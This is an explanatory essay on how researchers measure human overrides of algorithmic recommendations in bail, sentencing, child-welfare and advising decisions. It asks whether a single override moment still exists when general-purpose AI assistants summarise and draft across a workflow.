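# Does the Human Override Survive When AI Assistants Shape the Whole Workflow?

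## What is an override, and why do studies of discretion count it?

Rules rarely settle every case, so they leave part of the choice to a person, such as a judge, a caseworker or a loan officer. Discretion is that person's room to choose among permitted courses of action. Many of these people now work with software that predicts something about the case. Researchers who want to know whether people still have discretion when they use the software usually count overrides, which are final choices by a person that depart from what the tool recommended.

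Much of the evidence comes from bail decisions. In the United States, a judge decides shortly after an arrest whether the person may go free until trial and on what terms, such as a promise to return or a deposit of money (cash bail). In dozens of jurisdictions the judge also sees the output of the Public Safety Assessment, which *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes. The assessment uses the person's age and eight inputs about criminal history. From these it computes two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each jurisdiction then applies its own formula, which reflects local circumstances and values, to turn the scores into a recommendation about release, bail and monitoring. The judge gets the scores, the inputs and the recommendation in a printout or a computer file.

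The Public Safety Assessment is a narrow prediction tool, software built for one task that returns a bounded output. A judge cannot use it to summarise the police officer's sworn statement or draft the release order, but could use a general-purpose assistant for both. Such an assistant is built on a large language model and can follow instructions in ordinary language to do many kinds of task. If it also takes actions itself over many steps, such as filing the order and notifying the jail, it is an agent.

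The judge in this example holds the decision right, the recognised authority in an organisation to make a given choice and answer for it. The score does not bind the judge. As Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, courts must also weigh matters outside the assessment, such as statutory requirements. A decision right differs from discretion, which is the room to choose. If a statute required detention for a certain charge, the judge would still sign the order and answer for it, but would have no discretion. Discretion can also shrink while the rules stay the same. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of judges who used the Public Safety Assessment, describes a training in which judges heard that they kept final discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the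 tool if judges never followed it. One judge understood this as a firmer instruction to follow the recommendations than the training had given.

Courts have a practical reason to count how often judges depart from a tool's recommendations. Bechtel and colleagues note that a tool may change very little if judges set its recommendations aside, and that a court needs some idea of how judges will respond before it can plan how many people it will have to supervise. Frequent departures can also change who is supervised, which may make the tool's predictions worse. Many lawyers worry instead about automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice when other information should count too. Both groups want the count because a high one can suggest that the tool is going unused, and a low one that judges have stopped using their own judgment.

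Court agencies include overrides in their routine statistics. *Measuring What Matters* (2011), a US monograph on performance measures for pretrial services, recommended tracking a "concurrence rate", the share of defendants whose detention or supervision matches their assessed risk. *Indiana Pretrial Outcome and Performance Measures* (2022), from the Pretrial Committee of the Judicial Conference, includes a version of this rate, with a formula and a list of the data each county should collect.

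### Four conditions for measuring an override

Bail is unusually well suited to counting overrides because it can provide all four things needed to measure an override: a dated choice by a named person, a recommendation expressed in the same terms as the choice, a record of both, and a comparison showing what the person would have done unaided.

The dated choice gives researchers an override moment, an identifiable point at which a person can accept or reject the tool's output. Indiana's measure uses the release or detention status the court orders on the date of the initial hearing. The moment was even more clearly defined in the four Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, where judges made the first decision on release by logging into an online system, with no hearing and no arguments from either side. They had the charges, a statement of a paragraph or two from the arresting officer,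 whatever criminal history they chose to look up and, in some cases, the Public Safety Assessment. The researchers could therefore obtain everything the judge had seen, which is rare in any study of real decisions.

Judges choose a form of release, so a score such as 4 out of 6 must be converted into a recommended form of release before overrides can be counted. If the conversion is imprecise, the count will be too. New York City's tool, which estimates how likely people are to return to court, has three outputs, which are release on recognizance (the promise to return), "consider all options", and not recommended for release on recognizance. The middle category covers release, supervised release and bail, so hardly any decision could depart from it. In *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) concentrate on the cases in which the tool recommended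 release.

The study by Bechtel and colleagues, which covers 8,486 people in a large southeastern county, has a different problem. It compares the judge's decision with the recommendation of a pretrial officer, a member of the court staff who prepares the case for the judge. Officers recommended detention for 78% of these people, although the local matrix that converts scores into release conditions includes no recommendation to detain anyone. The agreement rate of nearly 53% is therefore between judges and officers, and it reflects the tool only to the extent that the officers' recommendations did.

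Records are the easiest condition to meet, although they tend to lack detail. Indiana's minimum data include whether the court's order matched the assessed risk and the local release policy. The judge's reason for departing from them is optional, so a county can know exactly how often its judges override without knowing why.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, write that estimating what a recommendation does requires comparing decisions people make alone with decisions they make with the tool. Ordinary court data lack this comparison. Goh and colleagues had 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether judges considered the assessment at all, and more cases would not help. They write that the matches may be "largely coincidental".

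### Why the override rate does not measure influence

The two basic measures are simple.

adherence = cases in which the final choice matches the recommendation ÷ all cases with a recommendation

override rate = 1 − adherence

Indiana's concurrence rate is adherence under another name, multiplied by 100.

An override rate alone doesn't show how much a tool influences decisions. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases after seeing a tool's recommendation and agrees with it in 800, for an override rate of 20%. If the judge would have agreed in 780 of the same 1,000 cases without seeing the recommendation, then seeing it raised agreement by only 2 percentage points. Most of the agreement would have occurred anyway, because the judge and the tool were responding to similar facts, such as a long criminal record.

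Even the 2 points are only a net figure. If each case allows only two choices, the recommendation changed at least 20 decisions, but it could have changed as many as 420 if the judge moved towards the tool in all 220 cases where they originally disagreed and away from it in 200 of the cases where they originally agreed. That pattern is unlikely, but the totals alone cannot rule it out.

A simple model gives a more useful number. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) treats each judge as having a default decision, the one the judge would make without any tool, and some probability of following the recommendation instead. Call that probability responsiveness. If it is unrelated to whether the default already matches, then

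agreement with the tool = responsiveness + (1 − responsiveness) × default agreement

For the invented judge, 0.80 = r + (1 − r) × 0.78, which gives r = 0.02 ÷ 0.22, or about 9%. On this reading, the judge defers to the tool in about one case in eleven, and in most of those cases would have made the same decision anyway. The 80% is how often the judge agrees with the tool, the 9% is how often the judge defers to it, and the 2 percentage points are how much deferring raises agreement. Only the agreement rate comes directly from court records.

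*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports real figures of the same kind from a randomised trial of 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Chance determined whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, but the researchers knew its recommendation in every case. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) where the judge did not see it, and in 716 of 948 (75.5%) where the judge did. Counting overrides in the second group would give a rate of 24.5%. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so responsiveness under the model above would be about 19%.

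It is easy to mistake matching a recommendation for following it. In this trial's own table, judges' decisions matched the recommendations 70% of the time in hearings where the judge did not receive them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges who received the recommendations followed them.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Randomising real court cases is slow and needs the court's cooperation. Asking people how much a tool swayed them is much easier, but the study of judges' responses to explanations cites earlier experiments in which people underestimated the effect of algorithmic advice on their own behaviour. Psychologists can also observe the unaided choice with a judge-advisor experiment, in which a person records an answer, sees advice, and answers again. The "judge" is whoever makes the final decision, in court or elsewhere, as *Decision-aid or Controller?*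 (2023) explains. The advisor was originally another person but in recent work is often a model. The design has become close to standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them had participants decide both before and after the advice.

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is weight on advice:

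weight on advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose someone estimates the percentage chance that a defendant will miss a court date. The person first writes 40, then sees advice of 60, and settles on 45. The weight on the advice is (45 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.25, because the person moved a quarter of the way toward it. A weight of 0 means the advice didn't change the estimate, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted the advice entirely.

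The example is typical. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, put the usual average at 0.2 to 0.3. As their title suggests, people may ignore advice, take it whole or land somewhere in between, so the same average can describe quite different uses of discretion. An average of 0.25 could mean that everybody moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, or that one person in four adopted it outright and the rest ignored it.

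*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes some problems with the ratio. It falls below 0 when a person moves away from the advice and rises above 1 when a person overshoots it. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and unstable when the two are close. For example, someone who starts at 59, sees advice of 60 and ends at 62 has a ratio of 3, although their estimate barely changed.

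For a choice between two options, researchers often use the switch fraction instead, which is the share of first answers differing from the advice that the person then changed to match it. If the invented judge had recorded 220 first decisions against the tool and then switched 20 of them, the switch fraction would be 9%, the same as the responsiveness above. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed participants advice only when it contradicted their first answer. In a pre-study with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the advice confirmed.

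The design is clearer but less realistic. Bail judges do not normally write down a provisional decision before they look at the printout, and having to write one may make a person slower to change their mind. Someone also has to pose the question and fix the possible answers before the advice arrives, a limit that matters more for general-purpose assistants.

### Four possible answers

Suppose the bail judge asks an assistant to summarise the officer's statement, set out the available conditions of release and draft the order. The judge then reads the draft, changes a phrase and signs. The signed order records who made the decision and when, but it is hard to say what the judge would have decided without the assistant's help, or which part of the assistant's work was the recommendation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues,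 2025) argues that language models undermine the assumption of "discrete decision points" on which earlier studies rested. It is therefore unclear whether such work still contains a single moment of override.

The human override may disappear when an AI assistant shapes the whole workflow. The assistant would then influence the judge through the selection of facts, the framing and the wording, and the judge would never receive a recommendation to accept or refuse.

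A person may still make a decisive choice, but do so when writing the assistant's instructions, when setting limits on what it may do, or in a later review. Researchers who studied only the signature would miss that choice.

The override may instead become many small choices, such as whether to accept a sentence in the summary, a condition on the list, or a paragraph of the draft. Each would be a real chance to reject something, but none would determine the whole decision.

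The last possibility is that there was never a single moment of override. Riley (2024) notes from interviews with 74 people involved in pretrial work that pretrial officers can override a risk assessment just as judges can. If there were always several overrides, the judge's decision was only the easiest to count, and the assistant has made an old problem harder to ignore.

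## What did studies of narrow prediction tools find?

People who work with narrow prediction tools override them often, and the tools have usually changed decisions less than their supporters hoped. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reach roughly this conclusion in their review of risk assessment in criminal courts, where they found at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, frequent overrides, and little sign that judges defer blindly. Their search was not systematic, and nearly all the evidence comes from a few tools in the United States. They also left out software that retrieves law or drafts documents, so the review has no direct evidence about general-purpose assistants.

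These studies, and some from outside the courts, bear on three questions that are easy to confuse: how often people depart from a tool's advice, who does so well, and how use changes over time. How often someone overrides a tool doesn't determine how well they do it, and their habits can fade.

### How often people depart from advice

In the Dane County trial, chance decided whether the judge saw the recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases only, staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record. The judge then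 chose between a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court, and cash bail.

The judge overrode the tool in 24.5% of cases overall, but did so much more often when it recommended cash bail. According to counts published by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge chose a signature bond in 162 of the 335 cases (48%) where the tool recommended cash bail, and set cash bail in 70 of the 613 cases (11%) where it recommended a signature bond.

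Most of the overrides probably reflect an existing disagreement between the judge and the tool about how much risk justifies cash bail, rather than a reaction to the printout. In the cases where the judge never saw the recommendation, the same two rates were 15% and 57%. Seeing the printout narrowed the disagreement a little, but it didn't make the judge harsher or more lenient overall. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, out of 943 cases without the printout and 948 with it.

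A much larger study found almost the same split. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges detained 12% of the people the city's tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The overall override rate was only 18% because the tool recommended detention in 16% of cases. If the tool had recommended detention in half of cases and the judges had responded in the same way, the overall rate would have been 33%. Two courts can therefore have quite different override rates even if their judges respond to the tool in the same way.

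In this study, whether a decision counts as an override can also depend on whether the defendant can afford bail. The researchers counted defendants as released if they paid bail and as detained if they did not. If a judge set the same bail for two low-risk defendants and only one paid, the researchers would count the judge as following the tool in that case and overriding it in the other.

People can override a tool's recommendations often and still be influenced by them. In the same city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Virginia also had both frequent overrides and signs of influence. In the early 2000s the state added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk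 Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people the score marked for diversion. They then compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff, who should otherwise be much alike. Those on the low-risk side were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. This is good evidence that the recommendation affected sentences near the cutoff, but it can't show how the score affected people far from it.

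Some of that influence may come from the recommended action rather than the prediction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an account of the study, explains that judges' decisions changed even where the predictions had not. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. This is plausible because Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who goes on to reoffend has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. A judge who followed a lenient recommendation can cite it if the person reoffends. The 30–40% increase also shows that a tool with a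 "modest" average effect can matter a good deal in close cases.

Overrides are common outside the courts too, even where they take extra work. In Allegheny County, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool scores each report from 1 to 20 and flags the most serious as "mandatory", but a worker can decline to investigate a flagged report if a supervisor approves. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers investigated only 66% of flagged reports, excluding those that the law required them to investigate.

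| Setting | The tool recommended | The person chose | Share of such cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, recommendation shown | Signature bond | Cash bail | 11% |
| Dane County, recommendation shown | Cash bail | Signature bond | 48% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Release | Detention | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Detention | Release | 54% |
| Virginia, nonviolent felonies | Diversion from jail or prison | No diversion | More than half |
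| Allegheny County | Investigation | No investigation | 34% |

Leniency can't explain all of these figures, because judges in Virginia mostly rejected the lenient recommendation. A better guess is that people depart most from recommendations that would change what they were already doing. Virginia introduced its score to divert people whom judges had been sending to jail, and the Dane County judge was already giving signature bonds to most of the people for whom the tool recommended cash bail. If that guess is right, override rates for an assistant would depend heavily on how far its suggestions differ from existing practice, and a low rate might only mean that they match it.

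### Who departs well

Whether an override was a good one depends on what would have happened otherwise, and courts see only part of that. They can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who is then arrested again, but not when a judge sets cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

The Dane County researchers could not observe false positives directly, so they inferred the change in false positives from the change in correct decisions. People who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond either get one, which is a correct decision, or get cash bail, which is a false positive. Cases were assigned at random, so the total share of such people should be about the same in both groups. Any rise in correct signature bonds must therefore match a fall in false positives.

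Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate when the judge had the tool, but this doesn't show that the tool had no effect. In the slightly earlier counts that Imai and colleagues give for new criminal activity, mistaken signature bonds fell from 22.4% of cases to 21.3%, and correct ones rose from 52.4% to 53.1%. Together these put the error rate nearly 2 percentage points lower with the tool, with a standard error of nearly 4 points. A 95% interval would run from about 9 points lower to between 5 and 6 points higher. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are right that a transformative effect looks unlikely, but a helpful or harmful effect of a few points would be hard to detect in 1,891 cases. The data are also interim, covering the first 12 months of a trial that assigned cases for 30 months.

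Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the tool in every case would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly because it would have led to unnecessary cash bail. Angelova and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since their algorithm outperforms 90% of judges, but the two results conflict less than this suggests.

The Dane County comparison takes the tool's recommendations as they stand, although they called for cash bail more readily than the judge did. A tool can rank people well and still use a cutoff that a judge has good reason to reject. Angelova and colleagues remove that difference by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. They take the share of people the judge released, select the same share with the lowest scores, and compare how many of the released people missed court or were arrested.

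Comparing judges with the tool requires an estimate of how people whom judges detained would have behaved if the tool had released them. Angelova and colleagues could make this estimate because cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. They extrapolated from those judges' results to the rest. By this estimate, human discretion raised misconduct among released people by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. About 10% of judges did better than the tool, but the estimates are too noisy to identify reliably which ones.

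NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) found that stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool at similar rates, so counting overrides would not have distinguished them. They also overrode it at similar points on the risk scale and for defendants who looked similar in the data the tool used. They differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. After they heard an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent felony, their release rate fell, by about 12 percentage points at the lowest point in the paper's graph. The stronger judges showed no such drop.

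In hiring, how often people override a tool does seem to be somewhat informative. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied managers who could make exceptions to the results of a hiring test. According to a summary by Angelova and colleagues, managers who did so more often ended up with worse hires overall. This would make sense if most exceptions were mistakes. But the bail data show that a high override rate need not be a bad sign elsewhere.

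A fault in Allegheny County's system returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so hotline workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what the scores should have been and compared the two across 11,802 reports. Workers investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory flag, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which suggests that the workers had good reasons to investigate them.

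This doesn't necessarily mean that workers noticed the errors. Someone who ignored the score and listened to the call would produce much the same pattern, because a serious case may sound serious whatever its score. But the workers did use the score. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the flag, up from 58%, while the overall share of reports they investigated stayed near 45%. They seem to have combined the score with other information. They were less good at discounting scores that were too high, and for those a clear difference appears only at the top of the scale.

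All of these comparisons assume agreement about the goal. That is reasonable for bail in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but less so for sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that, among people with the same risk score and guideline sentence, young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter and Black defendants about 13% longer, after allowing for differences between judges. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. An override in favour of a young defendant may therefore be a mistake about risk or a correct decision about punishment. A legitimate aim behind the racial difference is much harder to find, but an override rate would count both kinds of departure in the same way.

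Stevenson and Doleac estimated that the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and that it would have raised it by 15 points if judges had always followed its recommendations. In the published version (2024), they add that strict adherence would also have reduced incarceration overall. Whether the judges were right to depart from the tool depends on how one weighs these two effects, which can't be decided by measuring predictive accuracy.

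### How use changes over time

Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia appeared to use the risk scores less over time, and they suggest that judges did not find them useful. Lawyers who worry about automation bias often expect the opposite, that people will rely on a tool more as they get used to it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the Virginia finding as a reason for less concern about automation bias, while calling for more studies that follow the same courts for years.

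The judges may have been right about the tool. A common measure of predictive accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin flip would get 0.5. Virginia's score got 0.579, and a more elaborate model that Stevenson and Doleac built from more data got only 0.591. A judge who stopped looking at the score lost one weak prediction and still had everything else needed to pass sentence.

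Other places show no such decline. In Allegheny County, investigations of high-scoring reports rose in the month the tool arrived and stayed higher through the end of the study period, 16 months later. The mid-Atlantic city had used risk scores since the mid-2000s, and more than a decade later its judges were still both responding to them and overriding them. This snapshot can't show a trend, but it makes it hard to argue that long use inevitably leads to either deference or neglect.

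How often people follow a tool's recommendations can also change for reasons unrelated to the tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed. A researcher who measured adherence only in the month before an election would have greatly overestimated how much these judges usually trusted the tool.

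The decline in Virginia judges' use of the score may not recur with general-purpose assistants. Judges could ignore the score without doing any more work, but someone who stops using an assistant has to go back to summarising and drafting by hand. The assistant may therefore stay in use even if the person thinks little of its judgement. Studies of assistants will probably still need to measure use more than once and record what else was changing at the time.

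### What the results depend on

Good overrides depended on information that did not come from the tool. The Allegheny County workers had the call itself and direct access to the county's records, so they could see the correct information even when the score was calculated from zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both the access and the experience mattered, though they could not test either. They also suggest that showing workers a neat list of the tool's inputs might have made things worse by discouraging them from looking at the original records.

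The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city depended more on others for information. They generally made up their minds before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, by reading a written report. It contained the tool's score and facts the tool did not use, including whether the defendant was homeless and any concerns a pretrial officer had added. The best judges improved on the tool largely by picking out the right facts from this report. If an assistant had written the report and left those facts out, the same judges might have had no basis for improving on the tool.

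The designs also need a recommendation that is the same whether or not anyone looks at it, as it was in Dane County. The researchers there also had to assume that a printout in one case did not affect the judge's decisions in others. That assumption could fail if the judge gradually learned what the tool tends to recommend. An assistant poses a more basic problem because its advice depends on what the person asks and how they word it, so in a case where nobody asked, there may be no particular recommendation to compare with.

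College advising comes closer to this kind of work. At Georgia State University, software estimated which students were at academic risk, and advisors met them and decided how to help. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied the records of five advisors who held 5,269 meetings as part of a randomised trial. Students in the programme earned better grades and graduated more often than the comparison group, although Georgia State was the only one of the trial's eleven institutions with significant benefits. After each meeting, the advisors recorded which of 20 kinds of help they had given, such as correcting a timetable or sending the student to see an instructor. The software predicted risk but did not recommend which kind of help to give, so advisors had no recommendation to override.

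Schechtman and colleagues instead tested whether the help a student received was related to later results in a way that the data available to an algorithm could not explain. Five kinds of help passed this test, and the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the advisors' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". That share is closer to an upper limit than to a measure of good judgement, because the test would pick up both advice that worked and advice given to students whose troubles were about to lower their grades anyway. The researchers proved that data on students, actions and results cannot distinguish expert choices from other choices without further assumptions.

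They therefore also read the advisors' 1,888 written comments to see what the advisors had known. Many mention money problems, career plans or personal circumstances that were not in any administrative record. In one example based on a real case, a student explained that a medical condition made it hard to walk long distances, and the advisor built a timetable with classrooms close together. The advisor used a great deal of discretion without rejecting any recommendation.

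## Was there ever a single override moment?

People who receive recommendations may, like the Georgia State advisors, use much of their discretion at points other than accepting or rejecting them. Courts and agencies usually record one final choice per case, and experiments usually ask for one final answer, so case records and experiments would both show a single override moment even if the work contained several. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), most studies of people and AI use isolated decision tasks in laboratories or on crowdsourcing platforms, and researchers need to observe workplaces to see how time pressure and limited resources affect decisions.

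### What people did around the score

The data include one decision for each report to Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, whether to investigate, but a good deal happens before that decision. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews with nine call screeners, who take the calls and write the reports, and four supervisors, who make the final decision.

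A screener questions the caller, searches the county's records, and enters the people involved and the type of allegation. These entries affect the score. One worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when choosing the types, so as not to raise the score unfairly. Others ran the tool with and without a family member to see how the score changed. They did this mainly to learn how the tool worked, since the county deliberately told them little about it, and they couldn't change much without making the record inaccurate. But if a worker's cautious entry lowers a score and the worker then agrees with it, the case will appear in the data as a worker following the tool's recommendation, even though the worker helped produce that recommendation.

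It isn't entirely clear when screeners began to take the score into account. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that screeners made a recommendation first and ran the tool afterwards. Kawakami and colleagues describe screeners using the score to make the recommendation. The two papers share several authors and seem to describe the same visits, so practice probably varied. One screener said the tool had never changed their recommendation, but the researchers watched this person switch from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," the screener said, although the score was too low to trigger the mandatory flag. An analyst who had only the supervisor's final decision would miss this change.

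Other people influenced the decision too. The official procedure assigns one screener and one supervisor to each report, but colleagues discussed difficult cases over the cubicle walls. Supervisors could send a report back for more information or ask a field worker to make a preliminary check. Some workers had attended or heard about monthly meetings on how often staff overrode the mandatory flag. Some said they occasionally agreed with the score against their own judgement so that nobody would accuse them of not using the tool. They also found it tedious to write the justification required for an override. Caseworkers applied pressure in the other direction by complaining about unnecessary investigations, and one supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare them the work.

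The same recorded agreement can come from a worker who found the score persuasive, one who had already reached the same view, or one who wanted to avoid trouble with management. These cases come from thirteen people in one office, so they can't show how common each reason is.

Most of Pennsylvania's judges, by contrast, never looked at their tool. Since 2020 the state's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument has estimated the chance that a person awaiting sentence will be convicted again. The judge doesn't see the estimate. If the risk is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on the sentencing form, usually to suggest that the judge order a pre-sentence investigation, a background report from the probation department. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission.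 Only two judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting whether they ordered a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where on the form it appeared.

The judges already had settled habits. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in more serious cases, and some almost never. An override rate calculated from their orders would therefore mean very little. A judge who always ordered reports would appear to follow every recommendation, and one who never did would appear to override them all, even if neither had read the form.

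Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, and they probably knew more about such tools than their colleagues. This makes the finding more convincing, because less interested judges are unlikely to have used the tool more. The commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

Pruss did find discretion elsewhere. Judges said that probation officers had a great deal of freedom in how they prepared the reports, and in one county the officers recommended a specific sentence. Pruss regards this as some support for the thesis in Brayne and Christin's *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2020) that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation.

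Brayne and Christin base their argument on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. As Pruss summarises their research, Brayne observed Los Angeles police officers using predictive policing software, and Christin observed prosecutors and judges using a pretrial risk assessment. In both places, people feared that managers would use the tools to monitor them and limit their discretion. Some responded by dragging their feet, and others by manipulating the data until the system was useless. Manipulating the data happens before the tool makes a recommendation, so a count of overrides would miss this resistance.

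"Displaced" implies that the discretion used to be somewhere else. That may be true of police officers who began to manipulate data after the software arrived. It is harder to establish for the probation officers, who may have had the same freedom before 2020. Many judges also told Pruss that the reports rarely changed a sentence, so the probation officers' discretion may have had little effect on sentencing.

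### Does "decision" name an event?

Organisational researchers were arguing about this long before courts had risk scores. In *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes*, Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret (1976) examined 25 decision processes, including a small firm's decision to build a new plant. They complain in the opening (reposted by Value Investing World, 2007) that researchers had concentrated on routine operating decisions because these were easier to describe precisely and analyse with numbers, a criticism that could also apply to research on bail decisions.

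Their model has three phases: identification, development and selection. *Strategic Decision Making* (Nickols, 2015) lists the seven routines within them as recognition, diagnosis, search, design, screening, evaluation and choice, and authorisation. Interruptions can send the process back to an earlier routine. The overrides counted in the bail studies belong to the selection phase. Someone who diagnosed the problem or designed the only workable solution may have influenced the decision more than the person who made the final choice, but would not appear in an override count.

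Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), in *Opening up Decision Making*, question whether a decision is always a real event. They describe the usual method as picking out the moment of final choice and working backwards to what led to it. They compare this to tracing a wave back into the ocean, since a wave is easy to identify when it breaks but has no clear starting point. They also cite Schwenk's suggestion that interviews can make decisions look more orderly than they were, because the questions assume a series of stages and people remember events as more logical than they seemed at the time.

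Their own example is a father and daughter furnishing an apartment. The daughter has said the colour scheme will be black, but nothing in the shop looks right until she notices a black stool that would suit the white counter. Within an hour they have picked out a table, chairs, cutlery and a rug. Someone studying the purchases would see many separate choices, although choosing the stool had largely determined the rest.

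The policy scholar Carol Weiss, whom Langley and colleagues cite among the critics of stage models, argued that a policy may also build up from small steps that nobody regards as the decision. The Pennsylvania tool developed in much this way, although there was a formal vote at the end. The legislature required a risk assessment for sentencing in 2010. After years of hostile public testimony, the sentencing commission stopped showing judges the score, dropped a chart comparing the defendant with others, and began predicting reconvictions instead of arrests. The tool eventually recommended only a background report, which was less controversial than advising on the sentence. These changes had largely settled what the tool would do by the time the commission voted to adopt it in 2019, and judges went on to ignore it.

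This argument applies less well to bail. Langley and colleagues are mainly concerned with decisions that managers make over months or years while dealing with many other issues. A bail order takes effect at a known time and sends a particular person home or to jail. Some large organisational decisions are also fairly orderly. Langley and colleagues cite a study by Hickson and colleagues of 150 decisions in 30 British organisations, which identified three types of decision process, one of them roughly matching the traditional sequence of stages. Langley and colleagues themselves call "decision" a construct that is often useful and sometimes misleading.

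Researchers were describing something real when they wrote about the override moment. The Utah judges had one when they logged in, read a short file and chose a form of release. In Allegheny County the final decision was also real, but it was the last of several choices, although in the data it appeared to be the only one.

### What oversight policies ask of people

Legislators have also relied on the override moment. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision. A law can create such a moment by requiring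 someone to approve each result, but Green argues that people often can't do what the law expects of them.

An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each result without really examining it. Giving that person real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people tend to defer to automated advice when they shouldn't and reject it when they should follow it. Policies on meaningful involvement usually call for a person who has the authority to disagree, understands the algorithm, and weighs all the relevant information. Judges already have that authority. Explanations are meant to help people understand the algorithm, but in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Weighing all the information is difficult because a tool can change what people pay attention to. In simulated cases, judges, law students and members of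 the public gave more weight to risk when they saw a risk assessment, possibly without realising it.

That last finding also complicates counting overrides. A judge might reject a recommendation to detain someone but, because the score drew attention to risk, impose stricter release conditions than they would have otherwise. The record would show an override even though the tool had influenced the order.

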